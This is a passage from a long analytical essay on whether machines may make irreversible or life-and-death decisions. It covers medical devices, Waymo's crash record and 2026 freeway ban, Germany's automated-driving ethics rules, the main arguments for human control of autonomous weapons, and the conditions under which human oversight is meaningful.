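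The tasks are also narrow. Each machine assesses one thing it can measure, such as a heart rhythm or a distance. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, has published requirements for Auto GCAS, including that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. It does not control where the pilot flies the rest of the time.

Consent matters, but less than people tend to assume. The heart patient agreed to the implant, and a pilot knows what the aircraft will do. The stranger on the station floor did not agree to the shock, but we assume almost anyone would want it. The driver behind a car that brakes sharply for a shadow hasn't agreed either, and might well object.

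The most important reason is probably that a mistaken activation usually does little harm compared with a missed one. Suppose a needless activation kills one person in 10,000, while a needed one saves nine in ten. Then activating saves more lives than it takes on average whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about one in 9,000. Designers still require a much higher probability, since a pilot who kept getting false alarms would stop trusting the system or switch it off. The machine's default is to protect the life of the person it acts on.

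Such a device can win acceptance before it has much of a record. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small plane by itself in an emergency, is on more than 2,500 aircraft. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, found only one recorded real-world activation, which was successful. Driverless cars have had a much harder time winning acceptance, despite a far longer record.

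### Driverless cars and the German rules

A driverless car has to act as fast as the other devices, but its task is much wider, with thousands of kinds of situation to handle. Most people near the car never agreed to its presence. It is also less clear what the car should do by default, because a swerve that saves one person may kill another.

Germany tried to settle that last problem early. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a fourteen-member commission, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers and theologians, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. Under these rules, authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. In an unavoidable accident, the car must protect people before animals or property. It must not choose between people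 by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and nobody may weigh one victim's life against another's. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice anyone who had no part in creating them.

The commission concluded that no programmed answer to a true dilemma, one life against another, can be beyond ethical question. It drew on criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but may not be guilty, because a court looks back at the circumstances and the pressure on the driver. The commission didn't think anyone could write that kind of judgement into a general rule in advance. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the Technical University of Munich's interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, had the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

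The commission's example is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer has already decided what the car will do, the decision may be right, but the driver didn't make it. In the commission's view, people would then no longer govern themselves in the moments that matter most. This argument is about the driver's freedom, so it gives the children no reason to prefer a human driver. They would presumably prefer whichever driver was less likely to hit them.

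The rules don't forbid all programming about victims. The commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of people hurt might be justifiable, and compared it with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. Likewise, a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in the interest of even the eventual victim, before anyone knows who that will be. The commission therefore relied on the difference between statistical and identified people, which someone can exploit by deciding early enough. Its safeguard was to require that the risk be lowered equally for everyone, so a program that made roads safer on average by moving danger from passengers to cyclists would fail.

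The members couldn't agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them, and asked for more research. They also knew that their rule about property was crude, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and hitting the wrong installation might black out a city. They adopted it anyway because it was feasible and would reduce harm in most accidents.

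The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017 (Bird & Bird, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, 2017). France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) also discussed unavoidable accidents but made no specific recommendation about them.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

By 2026 the argument over driverless cars had moved from cliff scenarios to crash rates and roadworks. Waymo calculates that over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (roughly 180 instead of more than 1,000). Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% lower, at about three instead of 58. Because that figure combines deaths and serious injuries, it isn't a death rate.

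The figures are also relevant to the German commission's condition. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so Waymo doesn't seem to have protected its passengers at the expense of people outside. Rear-end injury crashes fell by less, 48%, but no group in the data appears to be worse off.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent count for 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, very close to Waymo's result. Crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco. The institute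 warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because other companies don't disclose their mileage.

Both comparisons are with human drivers in general, including drunk and sleepy ones, so the standard is low for a machine. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the problems occurred.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes what led to the ban. Six days earlier, three cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There was no collision and nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway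 rides in every city, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

Waymo had already tried to fix the fault. In July it told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that it was recalling 3,871 cars because they might enter freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo wrote that the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the company's safety committee had been reviewing one event from 11 April and five from 19 April.

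The safety record and the ban are compatible. A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still have a dangerous blind spot, which is worse than one driver's because every car with the same software shares it. A related difficulty, the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua, is that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles from two years ago are weak evidence about the present version.

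### Deciding each case or deciding beforehand

In all these examples, people made decisions in advance. The cardiologist set the heart rate at which the implant would act. Waymo's engineers set the priorities among hazards, and the company judges whether a version of the software is safe enough before releasing it. State officials then decide where it may run. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a larger operating area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, but no official decided whether a car should brake for a particular pedestrian there.

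These early decisions are like the hospital board's standing order about the painkiller pump, and they allow the same two readings of UNESCO's rule. Under one, case-by-case determination, a person decides each case before the decision takes effect. Under the other, advance determination, a person decides which kinds of case a machine may handle and on what terms, and the machine then acts alone.

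Supporters of advance determination can cite UNESCO's allowance for ceding control "in limited contexts". They can also argue that early decisions are often better, because an official has months, crash data and outside advice, whereas a driver has about a second. The approval can also be challenged and withdrawn, as California showed in November. People and companies can still be held responsible. Paragraph 42 of UNESCO's Recommendation assigns responsibility to everyone involved according to their role. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that under California rules approved in April 2026, police can cite the company for a driverless car's traffic violations.

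Requiring a person to make the decision can also cause harm. If Waymo's figures are right, average human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same miles. Supporters of a rule meant to protect life would have to justify those additional crashes.

The objection is that almost any machine would then comply, since somebody always approves it. A commander could approve a category of targets in the morning and leave software to find targets in that category all afternoon. Whoever approves a category also can't foresee every case it will cover. The priority that sent cars into construction zones presumably made sense for the hazards its designers had in mind.

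The limits also tend to widen. Waymo's driverless cars spent years on ordinary streets before the company offered freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, and the state approved a larger operating area the same month. Each extension may have been reasonable, but a restriction to "limited contexts" doesn't mean much if regulators approve every application to extend them.

The objection seems right about open-ended approvals but wrong about defibrillators. The difference is whether people decided beforehand what should happen in this kind of case or only approved a machine that would work it out. The cardiologist decided that the defibrillator should shock the heart if it goes into a particular rhythm, and the makers of Auto GCAS also decided beforehand what it should do. In both cases the machine carries out a human decision, and someone could check afterwards whether it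 did so correctly.

A self-driving car's behavior can reflect a malfunction, priorities set in advance, or a decision left to the software. Everyone involved would have agreed beforehand that the car must not drive into a closed lane, so if it fails to see the closure, it has malfunctioned, and nobody has ceded a decision about closures. If it enters the lane because it gives other hazards too much priority, the designers, or the training process they chose, had set an order of importance that was wrong for roadworks. And if a car ever meets the children on the hillside road and its makers have left the response to whatever the software learned from its training data, no human has determined that response, either in advance or at the time.

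On this view, people can satisfy the rule by deciding in advance, but only for the cases they thought through. In other cases, the machine needs something safe to do. The German commission required a car in an emergency to reach a "safe condition" without human help. An F-16 near the ground can climb, which is nearly always safer. A car in the fast lane of a freeway has no direction that is as reliably safe, and stopping there may cause a crash. Waymo's remote staff can help a car that is waiting with a problem, but they can't do much for one that has only a second to act.

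## Arguments for and against reserving these decisions to humans

Few people object to machines that restart hearts or pull fighter jets out of dives, but weapons are more contested. Most writing on whether machines may decide who dies concerns autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Five arguments for leaving the decision to a person recur. They rest on different premises, so someone can consistently accept one and reject the other four.

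A weapon can look more independent than it is. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians after homing in on the gas tanks at a filling station. The New York Times reported that the drone was fully autonomous. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, doubted this. In a Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that a person had decided the drone would attack gas tanks and had chosen which station to fire it at, which left little for the drone to decide. The arguments for and against reserving decisions to humans apply most clearly to systems that make more of the decisions themselves.

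### Dignity

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must first consider what that person's life is worth, even if the person is an enemy soldier.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand what a life is.
3. Therefore, letting a machine decide to kill wrongs the victim, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person.

The best-known official version of this argument comes from Heyns (2013), then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns supposed that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and save lives on average, and asked whether letting them choose whom to kill would still be inherently wrong. If so, no amount of technical skill could justify using them. Heyns thought that a human being somewhere has to make the decision and take responsibility for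 each life lost, and that machines "lack morality and mortality". Heyns told the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

Asaro (2012), a philosopher who co-founded a campaign group against autonomous weapons, had already argued that the law requires people to make these decisions. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* starts from the rule that an attacker must weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Asaro reads the law as requiring combatants to deliberate about the lives at stake, so a machine that reached the same answer would not comply. On this view, a killing is arbitrary unless a person made the decision in that particular case, with enough time, training and information to think about it.

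Religious leaders have reached the same conclusion. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and the Vatican repeated this in a document on AI in January 2025. Camosy (2026), a Catholic bioethicist, argues in the newspaper essay *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* that leaving human lives to robots without human input goes against the principles of our civilisation.

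Premise 1 is hard to reconcile with ordinary warfare. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates at night doesn't know who is there, yet few people think artillery is wrong in itself. A hateful soldier may consider the victim only with contempt. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, granted that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is fairly strong, but still thought the case for regarding these weapons as evil in themselves was enough to support a ban. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), describes the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones as "illusory". If an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians, choosing it may even be more respectful.

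Defenders of the argument can answer that a person, not the shell, chose the coordinates. That person could have refused to fire, and did wrong if they gave no thought to who might be there. A machine has no duty to consider this. Eggert argues in *Autonomised harming* that the problem is general, arising for self-driving cars as well as weapons, because our moral rules about harming people assume that whoever does the harm has rights and duties, and AI systems have neither.

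This answer saves premise 1 by weakening it. The premise now requires only a human who could have considered the victims and had a duty to. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a particular convoy meets that requirement about as well as the artillery crew does. The argument is stronger when the commander describes the target loosely, because there is then nobody in particular to consider. Sparrow's recent remarks in the Jacobin interview fit this weaker reading. Sparrow found it hard to worry much about modern anti-tank mines, which can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle and sometimes count vehicles so that a whole column is inside the minefield before the first mine explodes. On the strict version of premise 1, these mines should be troubling too, because tanks have crews and nobody considers the crew members individually when a mine explodes.

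Potential victims, such as villagers who live next to a military base, would presumably prefer whichever weapon is less likely to hit their village. That preference doesn't quite settle whether a human should decide, because people can have a claim to a procedure even when another one would treat them better on average. Heyns notes that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, and a lottery that happened to acquit more innocent defendants would not make up for the missing hearing. But a hearing gives the defendant a chance to speak, which a person under a drone doesn't have whether a human or a machine decides. It is therefore less clear what the victim gains from a human decision than what a defendant loses in an unfair trial.

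### Responsibility

1. Killing in war is permissible only if somebody can fairly answer for each death.
2. If an autonomous weapon picks its targets in ways that nobody could predict or control, neither its makers nor its commander can fairly answer for what it does.
3. The machine can't answer for it either.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem, which he called a responsibility gap. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists Matthias among several writers who have discussed the problem in terms of punishment, and credits Sparrow with the most developed version.

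Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have bombed them to frighten enemy troops who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers charging the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and finds none of these options satisfactory.

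Sparrow supports premise 1 with one argument about respect and another about deterrence. The first is that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The second is that courts can't deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit. Premise 1 still allows for accidents, since Sparrow objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the deaths. The objection extends to anti-personnel mines, because the people who lay them don't decide which passers-by they will kill.

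Critics usually target premise 2. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that it overlooks commanders' control over whether a weapon does harm at all, since they decide whether to send it. According to Reason's *Killer Robots*, the lawyers Duncan Hollis and Peter Margulies similarly argue that states and commanders already answer for the forces they command and could answer for robots in the same way. It also seems odd to treat unpredictability as an excuse. If an officer releases a weapon near a town without knowing what it will do there, that is a reason to blame the officer more.

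DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, treats AI as the latest step in a long history of growing distance between the people who use force and the people who suffer it, following artillery, strategic bombing and long-range missiles. In the chapter's view, AI speeds up this trend without changing the underlying moral structure.

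Heyns took the gap seriously but also listed ways to close it. Armed forces could assign responsibility before each mission, or divide it among several people. They could fit recorders to every weapon and review the footage after every death. Legislators could change the rules on command responsibility. Under those rules, a commander is normally guilty only if they failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that a subordinate was planning a crime, and it isn't obvious how anyone should have known what a learning machine was about to do. Suing the manufacturer would be little help to most victims, who would have to bring the case in a foreign country and often couldn't afford to.

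Supporters of the argument can reply that the commander in Sparrow's example may be guilty of recklessness for sending an unreliable aircraft, but did not decide to massacre prisoners. If the aircraft had a good record and the mission was sensible, the commander wasn't reckless either, and what would have been murder by a human pilot becomes an accident with nobody at fault. Naming a responsible person in advance doesn't change that, and may only supply someone to take the blame for a machine they had no real power to stop. Asaro thinks engineers who design such a role are themselves acting irresponsibly.

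A mistake that kills someone may enter the software during training, years before the strike, making it very difficult to trace the death to whoever made the mistake. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, cites the lawyer Laurie Blank's term for this, "temporal accountability collapse". In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, Pope Leo XIV made a related complaint, that political and military leaders escape responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

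In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, describes what it is like to answer for a decision. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon in Afghanistan that was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos remembers telling the commander at once that it had been "my decision and my responsibility".

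That is what premise 1 requires, and no machine could have done it. But it didn't protect the two wounded men. Responsibility after the event helps victims directly only if it makes people more careful beforehand, and Ramos seems to have been careful already. Heyns's remedies also leave a fairly narrow gap, covering only harm from a well-tested weapon in a sensible mission. The law could fill that gap by making the state pay regardless of fault. This would satisfy the practical reason for premise 1, but not the relatives in Sparrow's first reason, who want to know who decided and why.

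### Error

1. AI systems can fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee.
2. Copies of a program share its faults, so one fault can repeat across thousands of decisions.
3. A person who has to approve each decision would catch many of these failures and add few new ones.
4. If a decision is irreversible, finding the mistake afterwards is too late.
5. Therefore, a person should settle irreversible decisions before they take effect.

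Wimmer and Doneda (2021) give a harmless example of premise 1 in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, a Brazilian article on human intervention in automated decisions. In October 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle installed cameras with ball-tracking software so that fans could watch from home during the pandemic, but the cameras kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball.

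Similar confusion in a war zone would kill people. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) describes a frightened civilian whom a machine may mistake for an attacking fighter. Heyns adds surrendering soldiers and a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. Ramos's example is a child crouching by the road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software can also learn old mistakes from its training data. According to Responsible Statecraft, American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town, and software trained on those campaigns could do the same.

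Premise 2 is about how mistakes are distributed. If 1,000 sentries each make one decision a day and get 1% of them wrong, they will make about ten mistakes a day, or 1,000 over a hundred days. A thousand copies of a program might make no mistakes for ninety-nine days and then all make the same one on the hundredth, when it is foggy. The average is identical, but anyone who inspected the program's record on the ninety-ninth day would have found no problem. This supports letting someone halt the whole fleet more than it supports having someone approve every decision. Using identical copies also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a fault in all of them at once, which nobody can do with sentries.

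Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known opponent of premise 3. His case begins with how badly people behave in war. Soldiers shoot out of fear when they can't tell whether a stranger is armed, while a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone attacks it, because losing a robot matters much less than losing a soldier. Heyns, summarising arguments of this kind, agreed that robots would not act from revenge or panic and would not rape. Arkin also proposed an ethical governor, a component that checks each action before the weapon takes it and blocks any that its constraints prohibit. Programmers translate the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into these constraints.

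If Arkin is right, a human veto could cost lives. Suppose air-defence software classifies 1,000 approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 20 wrong. An officer who can overrule it corrects half of those mistakes but also reverses 2% of the 980 correct classifications. That leaves about 30 mistakes instead of 20. To reduce the total, the officer must reverse fewer than about 1% of the correct classifications, which is a demanding standard for a tired person. Both kinds of mistake can kill, because classifying a friendly aircraft as hostile can get it shot down and classifying a hostile one as friendly can let an attacker through.

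Heyns reports the view that armed forces might be obliged to use autonomous weapons that follow the law better than people do, much as human rights groups have argued for precision bombs over cruder ones. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical and that a ban would be counterproductive. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more narrowly that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when and where commanders may use these weapons but can't support a blanket ban.

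Asaro replies that people can benefit from the better machine without letting it decide. Software that recognises civilians well could advise a soldier, and remote control already takes soldiers away from the danger that makes them panic. Ramos agrees about advice, and thinks a system that could combine the sensor feeds and point out contradictions might have prevented the mistake in 2009. Leaving the decision to a person works as long as the person improves on the advice, but the air-defence officer was also getting advice and made things worse.

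Ramos's second reply is that the answer depends on where the fighting happens. The open ocean and the sky at high altitude contain few objects, and sensors can tell them apart, so autonomous weapons may work there. But Ramos believes that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in a ruined street full of civilians and disguised fighters, however much data or computing power it has.

The first half of that seems right, and if Deptula thinks mainly of air combat, it would explain why a retired general and a former platoon leader disagree. The second half is a prediction, and predictions about what machines will never do have often been wrong. Asaro recalls that a computer beat the world chess champion some forty years after researchers first said it would. Asaro argued that law, unlike chess, needs interpretation, which is true but doesn't show that machines will never be able to interpret.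 A supporter of the error argument would do better to say which tests a system must pass and in which surroundings, including conditions its designers didn't choose.

### Mercy and discretion

1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to.
2. People sometimes spare someone they are allowed to kill, and this restraint is valuable.
3. An autonomous weapon will attack whenever its rules allow.
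4. Therefore, replacing soldiers with such weapons removes a protection that people now have, even if the weapons never break the law.

Philosophers of war often discuss a sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing in a stream. The sniper may lawfully shoot, but real soldiers in that position have sometimes found that they couldn't. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) build on cases where the law leaves such a choice. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and follow the law better. But they object that the weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized", whereas the law's humanitarian purpose depends partly on people using less force than it allows. They also regard the freedom to refrain as part of human dignity, so on their account, leaving the decision to a person protects the soldier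 who makes it as well as the potential target.

Heyns similarly worried that a weapon that meets the minimum standard for soldiers will never fall below it but won't rise above it either, and that an army of such weapons would mean "giving up on hope for a better world". The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* also emphasises that people can choose not to kill when killing is permitted.

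Writers often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Malvisi (2026) writes in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* that Petrov broke protocol and refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. His decision was admirable, but he made it because he thought the alarm was false, not out of mercy. The story supports the error argument because a person noticed something the system hadn't taken into account.

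One objection to premise 3 is that designers can program restraint. They could set a weapon never to shoot first or never to attack an unarmed person, and Heyns mentions future robots that immobilise or disarm people instead of killing them. But such instructions are more rules, and there will still be people just outside them whom a decent soldier would have let go.

The more serious objection is to premise 2, because people who are free to show mercy can let prejudice decide whom they spare. If soldiers may lawfully attack 100 people from each of two villages, they might spare 20 from the village whose language they speak and 5 from the other. They would kill 175 people, while a machine that spared nobody would kill 200. Neither village is worse off than it would be with the machine, but the second has good reason to resent how the soldiers used their discretion.

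The soldiers in this example may do less than the law allows but never more. A military could preserve that arrangement by letting a person cancel any attack the machine proposes but not order one it rejects. The prejudice would then affect who is spared but couldn't add to the deaths, unless sparing one person endangered another. It often does. If a doctor bends the rules to give one patient the only available liver, another patient goes without it, and that patient's family would probably prefer a strict rule. Even in war, an enemy soldier who is spared may later kill someone.

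Mercy is therefore a good reason to let a person say no when refusing does little harm to other people, but not to let a person choose between claimants.

### Legitimacy

1. Those who hold power over people's lives must be open to challenge and removal from office.
2. Nobody can call a machine to account in this way.
3. Therefore, a human official must hold the power.

Asaro argues that whenever a government rules on somebody's rights, a human official must make the final decision, however well a machine performs. In courts, judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries argue over whether a general rule fits a particular case, and the right to due process is a right to have that argument in public. In armies, authority passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and each person along the way has a duty to oversee the next. Asaro thinks a machine can't take a place in that chain because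 it can't bear the responsibility that goes with the authority.

Wimmer and Doneda reach a similar view from data protection law. They argue that being faster and more accurate than an official is not enough to make an automated system legitimate, because somebody chose what to measure and can adjust those measures to suit a purpose.

A further argument is that the people who carry out orders can refuse them. Heyns repeats an observation that robots don't question their commanders or stage coups, and warns that a government could use them to suppress demonstrations or terrorise its own population. A ruler who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many of them to agree, but a ruler who uses machines needs only the few people who operate them. On this view, having a removable person at the top isn't enough, because refusals by people lower down are a check on that person.

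The weak point is premise 2, or at least what follows from it. An elected minister could approve an automated system, publish its rules and withdraw it after a scandal, and voters could then remove the minister. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had approved Waymo's driverless cars, did something like this when it barred them from freeways in November 2026. Many of the people who now make life-and-death decisions, such as nurses, Ranger platoon leaders and, in most countries, judges, aren't elected, and the public can't directly remove them. A ministry may even find it easier to switch off a bad program than to dismiss a bad official.

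One answer, based on Asaro's account of due process, is that a minister who approves a system in general hasn't heard from the people who will say the rule doesn't fit them. For most decisions, they can make that case later on appeal. But if a decision would kill them or can't be undone, someone with authority to depart from the rule has to hear them first.

This answer is much more convincing in court than in war. Enemy soldiers get no hearing from the army that attacks them, and they can't vote its political leaders out. Legitimacy is mainly a relation between a state and the people it governs, so the argument is strongest for policing, punishment, deportation and welfare. In war, requiring a human decision protects a country's own citizens, who have an interest in controlling what their government does in their name, more than it protects the people their army kills.

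### What each argument would justify

As Shany and Shereshevsky note, the robot ethics researcher Amanda Sharkey divides the debate into arguments about whether autonomous weapons can follow the law and arguments about whether anyone should use them even if they can. Only the second kind can support a permanent rule.

| Argument | What it would justify, if sound | Would reliable AI end the need for it? | Does it cover irreversible decisions that kill no one? |
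|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | A permanent ban on machines deciding to kill | No | Only if some lesser harms wrong people in the same way |
| Responsibility | A duty to name someone with real control, and a ban where nobody qualifies | Partly, because people can answer for what they can predict | Yes |
| Error | A rule that lapses, task by task, as AI becomes reliable enough | Yes | Yes |
| Mercy | A lasting power for a person to stop an action | Probably not | Yes, where an official is free to be lenient |
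| Legitimacy | A permanent rule that removable officials hold the power | No | Yes, when a state makes the decision |

People who accept different rows can support the same treaty for now but disagree sharply as the machines improve. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI in weapons that kill without human oversight. The science writer John Horgan notes in *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't rule out such weapons and wants more research until they work "reliably". This is the error argument, which commits Amodei to dropping his objection at some point, whereas Camosy's objection would still apply however reliable the weapons became.

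Heyns's recommendation was milder than the dignity argument would suggest. In his 2013 report, he called for states to adopt moratoria on testing, making and using autonomous weapons until they had agreed on an international framework, and he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them. A moratorium makes sense for someone who finds the dignity argument plausible but isn't certain of it, because states can lift it later but may find it very hard to get rid of weapons that every army already has.

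Sparrow doubted in 2007 that a rule requiring human approval would last. The manager of a US Army robotics programme had been quick to insist that a person would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow thought this would solve the problem only for a while, because the pressures that made armies want robots would also make them want to remove the person, who would slow the machine down as battles became faster. In the September 2026 interview, Sparrow still expected armies to hand more targeting decisions to machines "unless people band together to stop it".

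In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay published the same month, Schwarz (2026) proposed asking whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of what would make these weapons comply with the law. None of the five arguments addresses this directly, since each concerns a single decision to kill, but Heyns did discuss it. A government that risks no soldiers of its own may go to war more readily, so the total number of deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack from a safe distance would do little to prevent that.

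### Decisions that kill no one

UNESCO's rule also covers irreversible decisions that put nobody's life at risk. Asaro, writing about weapons, said that similar arguments might apply to automated arrests, deportations, evictions, refusals of healthcare and restrictions on voting. Heyns, also writing about weapons, described it as an assumption of most legal and moral codes that humans should decide whether to take a life or subject someone to "other grave consequences". Heyns contrasted these decisions with line calls at sports matches, where a machine only has to observe where a ball landed.

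The dignity argument is the hardest to extend to other decisions, because it originally depended on what is special about killing. An eviction can also be humiliating, and people may reasonably feel insulted when a program evicts them without anyone having looked at the file. But to cover such cases, the argument would have to claim that people deserve human consideration whenever a decision about them is serious enough, which would include many reversible decisions too. Pope Francis went at least that far in the 2024 address, saying that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over the choices AI programs make.

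Wimmer and Doneda offer a more practical way to sort these cases, by the consequences of a decision and by its nature. The consequences include its effect on fundamental rights and whether anyone can reverse it. As for its nature, some decisions have no answer that everyone would recognise as correct, or depend on values and perceptions that a machine can't be expected to account for. When a benefits office calculates a claimant's income, a person needs to check the result only if the software makes mistakes. A family court that decides which parent a child will live with is also judging what a good childhood is. In cases like this, they argue, human involvement can be an ethical requirement whether or not it improves accuracy. They would accept lighter human involvement where a system is transparent, easy to audit and unlikely to affect anyone's rights much.

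Under many data protection laws, human involvement is a review after the decision, which comes too late for a child who has already spent three years with the wrong parent. In such cases, the error argument and the option value of waiting support involving a person earlier.

Some irreversible decisions aren't about any particular person. If software that manages a river releases water at the wrong time and wipes out the last population of a fish, nobody has been denied a hearing or had their dignity ignored. The arguments about error and accountability still apply, but both would weaken once the software had a long and well-tested record. Anyone who wants a permanent human role in such decisions therefore has to rely mainly on legitimacy, arguing that only officials the public can remove should be able to give up something that belongs to everyone, including future generations.

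## Whether the human really decides: conditions and evidence

All these arguments assume that the person who decides last really decides. If the nurse presses the pump button forty times a night without ever looking at a patient, the hospital will record forty human decisions, although the alarm system will in effect have made them all.

A way to tell a determination from a mere approval is to ask what the person would have done if the machine had been wrong. A nurse who would have noticed and refused has determined the outcome, even on a night when every alarm is correct. A nurse who would have pressed the button regardless has only approved it. To pass this test, the nurse needs several things:

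- information that doesn't come from the machine, such as a look at the patient's chest
- enough time to use that information before the decision takes effect
- the competence to recognise shallow breathing and to know when the sensor tends to fail
- the authority to refuse, with a refusal that actually changes what the pump does
- no penalty for refusing, such as a manager who counts every override as a mistake

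Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking when a person can reduce the risks of an AI system. The person must have causal power over the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars all day may lack that self-control, because almost anyone's mind would wander. A penalty for refusing probably affects self-control too, or else it changes what the person wants.

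Meeting most of these conditions isn't enough. An expert with full authority and ten seconds per case is in much the same position as a novice, and so is an expert with plenty of time who can see only the machine's summary.

### Meaningful human control

In policy debates, "meaningful human control" usually means that a human is involved and has enough information, time and authority to change the outcome. The phrase became common in negotiations on autonomous weapons, where diplomats wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person just pushes a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Starting from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions, they proposed two necessary conditions.

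They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either did. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It therefore got the answer wrong when shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a weapon that recognises soldiers by their rifles would not be tracking its commander's reasons if it fired at a farmer with a shotgun.

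The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. The condition fails because no one meets both requirements.

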